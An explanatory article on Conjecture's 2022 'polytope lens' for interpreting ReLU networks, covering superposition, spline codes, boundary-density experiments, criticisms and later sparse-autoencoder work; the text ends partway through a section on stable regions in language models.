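# Conjecture's polytope lens and its move from interpretability to Cognitive Emulation

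## Background: neurons, directions and the problem Conjecture took up

The polytope lens is a way of describing what goes on inside an artificial neural network. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed it in September 2022 to address what should count as one part of a trained network when a researcher takes it apart to see how it works. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, and combinations of neurons, known as directions, are the usual replacement. The Conjecture team argued that both leave out something important, and proposed polytopes, which are regions of a network's internal space within which the same neurons are on. Within five months the company had moved its main effort to a different programme, Cognitive Emulation.

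According to Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), the company formed in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. It aimed to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, before the arrival of powerful AI, which it expected soon. In its founding announcement, Conjecture (2022) named the founders as Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. The company was funded by venture capital and planned to sell products. Its first research agenda included interpretability work meant to produce insights that would carry over to models with many billions of parameters.

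The proposal comes from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022). Sid Black and Lee Sharkey are equal first authors, and the nine other authors include Leahy and Alfour. The paper appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment, on 23 September 2022, and on the preprint server arXiv on 22 November.

### What a network computes

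A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its smallest working part, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result passes through an activation function. The most important one here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 outputs 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 when its inputs are 3 and 1. Inputs of 1 and 2 give 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is called the neuron's activation. A neuron is on when its activation is above zero and off when it is zero.

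A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs. Its activations, listed in order, form a vector, which is an arrow from the origin in activation space. This space has one dimension per neuron. If the rows of a matrix W hold the weights and b holds the biases, the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b) from its input x, and the next layer takes the result as its input. Transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, also contain this step. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a transformer's MLP block (the part that works on one position of the text at a time) as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ was ReLU in the original design.

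Without the activation function, adding layers would not let a network compute anything that a single layer couldn't. Two layers in a row would give W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which is still one matrix times x plus a constant, called an affine function. A deep network can compute more than an affine function only because its neurons turn on and off.

Training automatically adjusts a network's weights little by little until the outputs are good, so developers know the training procedure but not the method the finished network uses. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs from its internal parts. These methods can be strange. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, with a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers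 understood only in retrospect.

Sharkey and colleagues divide this reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The first step is already difficult, because the neurons and layers that make up a network aren't necessarily the right units for understanding its computation.

### Why single neurons fail

Single neurons were a reasonable place to begin. For about a century, neuroscientists held to the "neuron doctrine", the idea that one understands a nervous system by understanding the responses of its individual cells. With this approach they found cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches and cells in the visual cortex that detect edges. The approach had similar successes in artificial networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier,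 that respond to curves at a particular angle. When they rotated an image, the activation of one curve neuron gradually fell as that of the neuron for the next angle rose. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of it, and the result behaved much like the original.

Other neurons in the same network seem to respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while those that respond to a single thing are called monosemantic. Black and colleagues show neuron 233 in the layer inception5a, which seems to respond to dog noses, metal poles and maybe boats. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium reacts strongly to commas in lists, belittling adjectives such as "small" and "lame", and some prepositions.

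Researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and seeing that they fall into separate groups. But the groups might share some property that people miss. Olah and colleagues had stronger evidence that a neuron responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars was polysemantic. They generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, and these showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property.

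Polysemanticity makes the connections between neurons hard to interpret, and explaining a network requires understanding what those connections do. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron with five meanings that feeds another neuron with five meanings. The single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which researchers can't consider individually.

### Directions instead of neurons

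A direction is a linear combination, or weighted sum, of a layer's neurons. In a layer of two neurons, equal weights on both give an arrow at 45 degrees between the axes. A single neuron is a direction along one axis.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why it helps to study directions instead of individual neurons. Suppose two neurons represent two features, where a feature is some property of the input such as "contains a wheel", and each feature has its own neuron. If the feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features and look polysemantic, because the neurons no longer line up with the features. The two feature directions are still at right angles, so a researcher who measures along them recovers each feature exactly.

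The features-as-directions view generalises this. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and length along that direction shows only how strongly the feature is present. When several features are present, their vectors add. In the best-known example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The view also fits how neurons compute. A neuron's weighted sum measures its input along the direction of its weights, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature by having weights that point in the feature's direction.

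ReLU complicates this a little because it acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status. This is the usual explanation for why some features line up with single neurons.

### Superposition, and how ReLU copes with it

A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and a thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand. A network may benefit from many more features than that. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

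Nine days before the polytope post appeared, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in very small networks. They trained networks to compress artificial features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always active (nonzero) kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it kept extra features by letting the arrows overlap. When all five were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the arrows formed a regular pentagon. A purely linear version of the network never used superposition, however sparse the data.

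Overlap causes interference. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along its neighbour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows that when two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, a measurement along one of them returns 1.31 instead of 1.

ReLU makes interference between features tolerable by removing it when it is negative. For example, a network can store two features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only f₁ is present, h is 1, and the reading for f₂ is ReLU(−1), which is correctly 0. The readings are wrong only when both features are present, because they then cancel and both read as absent. If each feature is present independently with probability p, this happens with probability p². Shi and colleagues calculate that the ReLU readings recover a share 1 − p/(1 −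 p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% at p = 0.05, while the best linear reading recovers half for every p.

In the pentagon, some interference is positive, so ReLU alone would not remove it. Adding a bias of −0.31 reduces the false reading of 0.31 along a neighbour to zero. The bias also reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69, and the trained networks compensate by lengthening their feature arrows.

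Black and colleagues describe the same filtering between neurons. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron for cars takes input from both. Suppose its weights are 1 and 1 and its bias is −1.5. A cat ear activates only A, so the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the car neuron stays off. A car wheel activates both, so the sum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the car neuron turns on. Neither A nor B has a single meaning, but the network still gets the right answer because the bias keeps the car neuron off when only one of them is active.

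It is less certain how far real networks work like this. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy models, and Barez and colleagues, reviewing the field in November 2026, still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They treat the features-as-directions view similarly, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Finding polysemantic neurons does not settle whether a network uses superposition, since the rotated pair of features above produces them without it. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other possible causes of polysemantic neurons, including features that are not directions at all.

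The word "polytope" can cause confusion because Elhage and colleagues use it for the pentagons and triangles formed by feature directions, while Conjecture uses it for regions of activation space. Black and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two meanings.

### Two complaints against directions

Black and colleagues accepted much of this picture but objected to what they called its naive version, in which a direction has the same meaning for every activation vector that lies along it.

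Black and colleagues' complaint about crowding follows from superposition. If a layer holds more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap, and a measurement along one of them also responds to the others. Directions then have the same polysemanticity that was the reason for giving up single neurons. A defender can fairly reply that the overlap is harmless as long as ReLU removes the interference before it affects the output. But then a full explanation needs to include which neurons are on and which are off, as well as a list of feature directions. Black and colleagues add that every combination of active features produces its own pattern of interference, so it is hard to predict which neurons will be above threshold without running the network.

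The complaint about scale does not depend on superposition. If the length of an activation vector represents only strength, then scaling the vector up should produce more of the same output. This holds in a fully linear network, where tripling the activations in one layer triples every output score and leaves the highest-scoring answer unchanged. It can fail in a ReLU network. For example, a direction might feed two later neurons, P with weight 1 and no bias, and Q with weight 3 and a bias of −4. At strength 1, P outputs 1 and Q outputs ReLU(3 − 4) = 0. At strength 3, P outputs 3 and Q outputs ReLU(9 − 4) = 5. The input's direction is the same, but the output has changed from only P to mostly Q. This change depends on the bias, because in a ReLU network with no biases, tripling the input triples every activation and no neuron turns on or off.

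Black and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an image classifier. They gave it a photograph of a cougar and multiplied all the activations in a hidden layer by the same factor, which lengthened the activation vector without changing its direction. When the factor was large enough, the network's classification changed from cougar to cheetah.

Black and colleagues acknowledged that their demonstration also gives some support to the features-as-directions view. The new answers were quite often closely related to the old ones (a cheetah is still a big cat), which is roughly what one would expect if directions carry meaning. A network is also likely to misbehave when someone pushes its activations well beyond their normal range. Black and colleagues wanted to know where that range ends. A direction seems to mean one thing within certain limits, and the features-as-directions view offers no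 way to find them. That is a real gap for safety work, because a model's behaviour may stop being predictable at those limits.

Black and colleagues set out to amend the view of directions as the units of meaning rather than discard it. Other researchers had already used directions to work out InceptionV1's curve-detecting circuits and rebuild them by hand, and Black and colleagues thought that some directions plainly had clear meanings. They needed a unit that keeps a single meaning when the activations change in scale, and a way to tell when an activation vector has left the region where its direction can be trusted. Both needs led them to the boundaries in activation space where neurons turn on and off. Polytopes are the regions that these boundaries mark out.

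## Polytopes: definition, worked example and experiments

### Polytopes and spline codes

A ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b is on wherever w·x + b is above zero. The points where w·x + b is zero form the neuron's boundary, which is a line if the input has two dimensions, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane in general. The weights set the angle of the boundary, and the bias shifts it away from the origin.

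The boundaries of all the neurons in a layer divide its input space into regions called polytopes. Each polytope has flat sides and is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, though it may extend to infinity in some directions. All the points in a polytope turn on the same neurons, so the layer applies the same affine function, D(Wx + b), to all of them. Here D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. If another layer of weights follows, the result is W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which is also a single affine function as long as D stays the same.

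Later layers add more boundaries. A second-layer neuron has a flat boundary in the space of its own inputs, but those inputs are a different affine function of x in each first-layer polytope. In the space of x, the boundary is therefore flat within each first-layer polytope and bends where it passes into the next. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) plots these boundaries for a small network that separates a disc from the ring around it. The first layer's boundaries are straight lines, and those of later layers change direction only where they meet those of earlier layers. Hanin and Rolnick showed in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) that the regions are still convex as long as they are defined by the on/off state of every neuron.

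Black and colleagues label each polytope with a spline code. They choose a run of layers, from layer L to layer L+K, and list a 1 for each of the M neurons in those layers that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The code identifies a region of layer L's input space and records the path an activation vector takes through the chosen layers.

The mathematics was not new. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, had pointed out that N rectified linear neurons can divide a space into as many as 2^N regions, with a different linear model in each. The word "spline" comes from approximation theory, where it means a function built from simple pieces. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, showed that many standard networks are chains of max-affine splines, which take the largest of several affine functions:

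z(x) = max over r = 1, …, R of (a_r·x + b_r)

A ReLU neuron is the case with R = 2, where a₁ and b₁ are zero and a₂ and b₂ are the neuron's weights w and bias b, which gives max(0, w·x + b). The function that is largest at each point determines the regions, so there is no need to specify them separately.

InceptionV1, one of the networks that Conjecture studied, uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of values. Max-pooling also divides the space according to which value is largest, so the on/off code alone does not completely determine the affine function. GPT-2, which Conjecture also studied, uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU with no sharp switching point, so a code of ones and zeros is only an approximation. Balestriero and Baraniuk handled such functions in a later paper by replacing the ones and zeros with probabilities and using these to weight an average of the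 affine functions.

### How many polytopes there are, and why neighbours act alike

Most of the 2^N possible codes never occur. Sattelberg and colleagues give an example with two neurons, one on when x + y is above −1 and the other on when x + y is above 0. The second can't be on while the first is off, so only three of the four codes correspond to a region. Balestriero and Baraniuk trained a toy network with two inputs and 45 neurons in its first layer. When trained without batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations), that layer produced about 570 regions, although 45 neurons have about 35 trillion possible codes.

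Real networks still have a very large number of polytopes. Even for a simple network trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, Sattelberg and colleagues found that nearly every image was in its own polytope. There are too many polytopes to explain a network by describing each one, so the idea is useful only if they form groups that behave alike.

There is a good reason to expect this. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) states in a lemma that two polytopes whose codes differ by one neuron share a side. In a network with one hidden layer, if that neuron has input weights w, bias b and output weight v, turning it on adds v(w·x + b) to the output and changes nothing else. This term is zero at the boundary and grows linearly with distance from it. In a deeper network, the change also passes through the remaining layers, but it still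 starts with a single neuron.

Black and colleagues concluded that polytopes with similar codes should apply similar functions on average, provided that no weights are unusually large. They suggested measuring the difference between two polytopes' weight matrices directly, but did not do this in their experiments. Sattelberg and colleagues had some evidence that many of a network's affine functions are nearly interchangeable. They grouped the functions that a network applied to MNIST images and used one representative function per group. With 100 groups for each of the ten outputs, a simple network's accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 94.3%. The accuracy of the much larger ResNet-152 fell from 98.9% to 84.6%.

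Black and colleagues therefore proposed that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes that apply similar functions. Directions still matter under this proposal, because nearby activation vectors usually point in similar directions and the network is affine within a single polytope, as the features-as-directions view requires.

### A worked example

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to describe completely:

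a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = a − 2b

The boundaries are the lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂. They cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four polytopes. The first digit of each code is for a and the second is for b.

| Code | Where it applies | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 |
| 10 | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| 01 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −2x₁ + 2x₂ |
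| 00 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 |

Going from 01 to 11 turns a on and adds x₁ + x₂ − 1 to the output. This term is zero along the shared boundary, so y does not jump there, but its slope changes.

Suppose the sign of y is the network's answer, and the input is (0.4, 0.2). Neuron a is off because 0.6 is less than 1, and b outputs 0.2, so the code is 01 and y is −0.4. Doubling the input's length gives (0.8, 0.4). Neuron a then outputs 0.2 and b outputs 0.4, so the code is 11 and y is −0.6. At ten times the original length, the input is (4, 2), a outputs 5 and b outputs 2. The code is still 11, but y is 1, so the answer has changed.

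The code changes when the scale s reaches about 1.67, where 0.6s = 1. Beyond that point y = 0.2s − 1, so the sign of y changes only at s = 5.

Without the bias of −1, y would be 0.2 at (0.4, 0.2), and neither the code nor the sign of y would change at any scale. Nair and Hinton used this property in a network for comparing faces, leaving out the biases so that making a whole image brighter or darker would not affect the result.

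Boundary density measures how closely packed the boundaries are between two points. It is the number of neurons that differ between the points' spline codes, divided by the straight-line distance between the points. From (0.4, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.4), one neuron changes over a distance of about 0.45, so the density is about 2.2. From (0.8, 0.4) to (4, 2) no neuron changes, so the density is 0.

### Prediction 1: small regions with one meaning

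Black and colleagues derived three predictions about how boundaries relate to meaning. The first is that a polysemantic direction has several meanings because it overlaps with several regions of activation space, each with only one meaning.

To look for such regions, the team ran the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN on activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 language model. HDBSCAN groups points that lie in the same dense patch and leaves out isolated points. For InceptionV1, each point was the vector of all channels at one fixed position in the image. For GPT-2 small, the text came from the test set of the Pile, a large collection of English writing. They skipped the first 100 of the 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each sequence, sampled six evenly spaced tokens from the rest, and clustered their activations across all 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer.

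Most of the clusters looked monosemantic. Some clusters in InceptionV1 contained images of particular kinds of animal, and some in the later layers of GPT-2 small corresponded to strings of DNA or to specific emotional states.

Clustering the spline codes instead of the activations also worked. The distance between two tokens was the number of neurons that were on for one and off for the other. An early-layer cluster grouped "http" with "https", while one from a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Other clusters contained decimal points, expressions for spans of time, and references to figures and tables. Black and colleagues found this mildly surprising because a code discards the sizes of the activations. But each digit of the code places the input on one side of a boundary, and thousands of these constraints together confine it to a small region.

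Earlier work by Balestriero and Baraniuk makes the result less surprising. They compared images by counting how many of a layer's outputs had different codes. In later layers, an image's nearest neighbours came mostly from its own class, whatever their colour or shape. In early layers, the neighbours shared colours and shapes, and this was equally true of an untrained network and one trained on shuffled labels. Sensible groups of codes in early layers may therefore reflect similarities between the inputs more than anything the network has learned.

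Black and colleagues judged the meaning of clusters by looking at them, and the clustering shows only that small regions tend to have one meaning, not that directions have several. They tested directions separately, and the result partly went against their view. If a strong version of the polytope lens is right, even the best directions should cross many boundaries and change meaning with length. They found 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 small using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the activations as sums of a limited number of directions. Then they checked which spline-code clusters contained the activations most closely aligned with each direction.

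The NMF directions were also largely monosemantic, and the same procedure found such directions in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues accepted that both networks use directions to some extent, and that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer. Single neurons in both networks looked highly polysemantic. The experiment therefore supports looking beyond single neurons, but gives little reason to prefer polytopes to well-chosen directions.

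### Prediction 2: more boundaries between classes

The second prediction was that boundaries would be closer together between different classes of image than within a class. One reason is that when features overlap in superposition, neurons must turn off between them so that one feature does not activate the other.

Another reason is that classification often requires folding the space. Suppose one class lies at −1 and 1 on a line and another lies at 0. No single threshold separates them, even after an affine transformation. The neurons ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(−x − 0.5) sum to 0 for the class at 0 and 0.5 for the other, so a threshold on the sum separates them. The neurons' boundaries, at 0.5 and −0.5, lie between the classes. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) also separates the classes, but both of its boundaries lie at 0, where the second class lies. The need to fold is therefore a reason to expect that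 boundaries tend to lie between classes, but not that they always do.

Black and colleagues first tried to see the effect directly. They took a flat slice through the 40,768-dimensional input space of the InceptionV1 layer inception5a, passing through the activations of three images. They then computed the spline code at each point of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid on the slice. The boundaries were densest between the three images, but there were too many to make out any difference between classes.

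They then measured boundary density between pairs of images. They used density rather than a count because activations for images from different classes are further apart, and so have more boundaries between them anyway. They divided each density by the average over all pairs. In the trained network, density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes. An untrained network had no such gap, so the effect seems to come from training.

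Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, gave t(1873.3) = −14.7 and p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The gap was 14.7 times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation for it. Black and colleagues still called the gap small and pointed out that the axis of their chart started at 80%, which makes the gap look larger. If boundaries are nearly as dense within a class as between classes, most of them have little to do with the class label.

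The gap was larger in layers closer to the output, as they had expected. Early layers represent lines and curves, which can differ greatly between two photographs of dogs, while later layers represent things like fur and dog faces, which the photographs share.

Boundary density is calculated from only the two endpoints, so it misses any neuron that turns on and then off again between them. In another experiment, Black and colleagues moved step by step from one image's activation to another's and estimated the local density from 150 random points around each step. In layer inception3a, density was highest in the middle of the path, where the classification changed most often. They described this trend as relatively weak and the evidence as tentative.

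### Prediction 3: boundaries as the limits of a direction

Black and colleagues had turned to polytopes to find how far an activation vector can be stretched before its direction changes meaning. Their third prediction was that the network's classification would tend to change where the stretched vector crossed a dense band of polytope boundaries.

Conjecture's researchers scaled activations in inception3a up and down, as in the experiment that changed a classification from cougar to cheetah, and plotted the local boundary density alongside the score for each class. Density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original activation. The same peak appeared in every direction they tried, including random-noise directions, as if a shell of boundaries surrounded the origin. An untrained network had no such peak. They weren't sure why the shell exists, but suspected it is related to the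 geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface.

The untrained control may be less informative here than it was for the second prediction. Biases usually start at zero, which makes every boundary in the first layer pass through the origin. In Balestriero and Baraniuk's toy network, the 45 neurons of the first layer made 90 regions before training, the same number that 45 lines through one point produce. Scaling an input up or down crosses none of these lines. If the untrained InceptionV1 was in a similar state, it could not have had a shell. The shell in the trained network would then show that training had moved boundaries away from the origin, but not that they marked changes in meaning. The shell also appears in random directions, which is another reason to doubt that it marks changes in meaning.

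As Black and colleagues scaled activations up, the vectors crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the classification still changed many times in these sparse regions. They had not expected this, and judged their prediction partially supported. They concluded that boundaries seem to mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. The practical worry was mainly about the outer limit, where activations become unusually large.

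In the worked example, the answer changes without the input crossing a polytope boundary. The boundary density between (0.8, 0.4) and (4, 2) is 0, but the sign of y changes. The network applies the same affine function throughout, which is the sum of a constant −1 and a part that grows with the input, equal to 0.2 times the scale. This makes y negative at scales below 5 and positive above 5.

The same can happen between two classes in a large network. Within one polytope, each class score follows a straight line along a ray from the origin, and two lines with different constants can cross. The constants can matter a great deal at normal activation lengths. Balestriero and Baraniuk trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and its accuracy on new images was 80.6% with the constants and 34.6% without them. Stretching an activation far enough within one polytope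 has much the same effect as removing the constants, so a change in classification is not surprising.

The last boundary also doesn't indicate how far away such a change will be. If the weight on b in the worked example were −2.9 instead of −2, the code would still change at a scale of 1.67, but the sign of y would not change until a scale of 50.

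## Are polytopes a better unit than directions?

### The argument

The experiments gave polytopes only mixed support, so the case for them depends heavily on a theoretical argument. Black and colleagues make it over several parts of their paper, and it has four steps:

1. Trained networks make real use of their nonlinear steps, such as ReLU.
2. A description in terms of directions ignores those steps.
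3. Polytopes capture those steps exactly.
4. A description of how a network works should therefore include polytopes.

Black and colleagues gave two reasons to think that networks make real use of nonlinearity. Superposition needs ReLU to remove interference, and large networks perform much better than comparable linear networks. The second reason shows that nonlinear steps matter somewhere, but a network could still represent every feature as a direction and use ReLU only to compute new features from old ones. Black and colleagues accepted that polytopes might offer relatively little in that case.

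To be a better unit, polytopes must also make a network easier to understand. A network's weights describe it exactly too, but nobody can understand the network by reading them. Polytopes are hard to reason about, and they replace feature directions that hold everywhere in a layer with directions that may hold only locally. Black and colleagues were "not sure" whether the benefits outweighed these drawbacks. They also suggested that if interference between features is always negligible on the inputs a network receives, researchers might be able to predict its behaviour without using polytopes to track which neurons are on.

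### Do directions ignore nonlinearity?

In the forum comments, one reader denied that the features-as-directions view treats networks as linear. Researchers who hold this view interpret the directions that come out of a nonlinear step, then try to explain how the step produced them. A linear layer can only mix existing features, so a network needs nonlinear steps to make new ones.

For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(wheel + window − 1), where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The neuron is on only when both are present. A researcher who thinks in directions would say that it combines the two features into a new one, perhaps "car", while one who thinks in polytopes would say that its boundary separates inputs with both features from all the others. Both are right, but the first description also explains what the neuron is for. An account based on directions ignores nonlinearity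 only if it lists the directions without describing how the network computes new ones from them.

The same commenter pointed out that every ReLU network has polytopes, including one with random weights. So their existence isn't evidence that they help anyone understand a trained network. Black and colleagues' comparisons with untrained networks are the right kind of evidence, since the difference in boundary density within and between classes appeared only after training, although it was small.

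### LayerNorm and scale

Another objection was to the claim that a direction can change its meaning when an activation vector gets longer. Transformers such as GPT-2 apply LayerNorm before every attention block (which moves information between tokens) and every MLP block. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, divides the results by their standard deviation, and applies a fixed scaling and shift. Before the fixed scaling and shift, (1, 2, 6) and (2, 4, 12) both become about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). Doubling the vector doesn't change the MLP block's input, so it can't move that input into another polytope. The example in which a cougar turned into a cheetah came from an image classifier without LayerNorm.

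The commenter argued that LayerNorm should push training towards meaningful directions. They reasoned that the amount of rescaling depends on all the features present, so it would be hard for a network to keep a feature inside a particular polytope. Sharkey replied that this was reasonable and that the team had not thought much about LayerNorm. Sharkey added that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes can coexist, for example when every boundary passes through the origin, so stretching a vector never crosses one.

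The objection is strong for a single MLP block but weaker for a whole transformer. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum that carries information through the network. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the MLP block's update as x + MLP(x), which becomes x + MLP(LayerNorm(x)) in GPT-2. If x has length 1 and the block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the sum points 45 degrees away from x. If x is three times as long, the block with LayerNorm still adds the same vector, but the sum points only about 18 degrees away from x, so the next block receives a different direction. Scale also matters when one feature grows and the others don't, because this turns the whole vector.

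LayerNorm is also a problem for the claim that polytopes are exact. According to *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, the rescaling keeps the direction of a vector but bends the flat boundaries of polytopes. A network can even use LayerNorm as its activation function and learn to classify handwritten digits. Because LayerNorm divides by a number that depends on the input, a transformer is not affine even where the same neurons stay on. Attention has a similar effect, since it multiplies information from other tokens by weights that also depend on the input. Black and colleagues derived their polytopes for networks made only of MLP layers, where the claim of exactness holds if the activation function is piecewise linear.

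### What the clusters show

Most of the clusters Black and colleagues found had a single meaning. A commenter asked whether they had clustered whole activation vectors or projections onto one direction, and Sharkey confirmed that it was whole vectors. The commenter replied that the result shows only that a network places similar inputs close together, which most people would expect.

A stronger test would take one polysemantic direction and measure the length of each input's activation along it. If dog noses gave values between 1 and 2 and metal poles between 4 and 5, the direction would have different meanings at different lengths. The features-as-directions view does not predict this, because it treats length as how strongly a feature is present.

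Black and colleagues' own reasoning supports the commenter. They expected small regions to have one meaning because networks compute approximately smooth functions, and they thought any algorithm that groups nearby activations should find such regions. Someone who thinks directions are the better unit would expect the same clusters. Black and colleagues' experiment with directions from matrix factorisation came closest to the stronger test, and its result went partly against the polytope view.

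### Features that combine

Another commenter asked how polytopes would help someone add what photographs of sunny days have in common to a photograph of a duck. With directions, one can add the "sunny day" vector to the activations for the duck photograph, but a cluster of sunny photographs doesn't provide anything to add.

If 20 features can each be present or absent, 20 directions are enough to describe every input, but clusters might need a separate entry for each of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible combinations. Black and colleagues recognised this problem in their paper, describing clustering as a list of features of which only one can be active at a time.

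The commenter suggested finding neurons that are in the same state in all the sunny photographs and switching the duck's neurons to match. Sharkey called this one of the major questions researchers had to answer before polytopes could be really useful. Sharkey's own idea was to look for directions among the spline codes. Each direction would represent part of a path through several layers, and adding them might explain the whole path. But Sharkey expected the parts to share neurons and interfere with each other, and did not know how to solve this problem.

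Black and colleagues also suggested that researchers could explain a network in terms of polytopes by tracking how it moves regions of activation space from layer to layer. For example, two photographs of cats may start far apart and end up close together, while similar inputs with different meanings may move apart. This describes what happens to a whole representation but doesn't split it into features that a researcher could study separately.

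### Functions instead of regions

One commenter saw no advantage in studying polytopes over studying the function that each layer computes, because a polytope is only a region where that function has a constant slope. A researcher could measure how much the slope changes between two points instead of counting the boundaries between them, and this would also work for smooth activation functions such as tanh.

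Slope can be more informative than boundary density, as the earlier example with output y = a − 2b shows. Turning neuron a on changes the slope of y by (1, 1), a vector of length about 1.41. Turning neuron b on changes it by (−2, 2), which is twice as long. Boundary density counts each change as one boundary.

Sharkey replied by citing Balestriero and Baraniuk's extension to smooth activation functions. Their probabilistic codes make polytopes usable for GELU, but also remove the sharp boundaries needed to calculate boundary density.

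### Sparse autoencoders

Later research has not settled which units are best. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, still treated the choice of units as an open problem. By then, much of the field had gone back to directions, with better ways to find them.

The main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It computes a strength for every direction, f = ReLU(Ax + c), and rebuilds the vector as Bf + d. Each column of B is one direction. Training minimises

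‖x − (Bf + d)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many directions at once. The columns of B have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had co-written the polytope paper, published a Conjecture post on sparse autoencoders in December 2022. It relied partly on synthetic data, and Sharkey later accepted criticism that the team had not explained the assumptions behind the data well. A sparse autoencoder searches for a set of directions larger than the number of dimensions. Black and colleagues had called this search a crucial step, but doubted that such a set would be enough because it does not remove the problem of interference. Unlike clustering, a sparse autoencoder can describe a duck on a sunny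 day with several features active at once.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of forum notes by an interpretability researcher, describes tests in which researchers replaced a language model's residual stream activations with reconstructions from the best sparse autoencoders of the time. The model then usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This shows that the autoencoders' lists of directions missed something important, but it doesn't show that polytopes would have captured it.

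Researchers also disagree about how linear networks are. In 2023 Millidge argued that they may be almost linear, which would leave little for polytopes to explain. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* takes the opposite side on transformers, accepting that blocks add their outputs to the stream but denying that this makes the stream linear in any way that helps researchers much. Some features also don't lie along a single direction. One language model, for example, represents the number of characters in the current line of text along a sharply curved path in the residual stream. This departs from the features-as-directions view but doesn't involve polytope boundaries.

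### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison with polytopes in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took the last token's activations from two prompts, just after a language model's first layer. They then replaced one with each of 50 evenly spaced mixtures of the two and measured how far the model's final activations moved. They used Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

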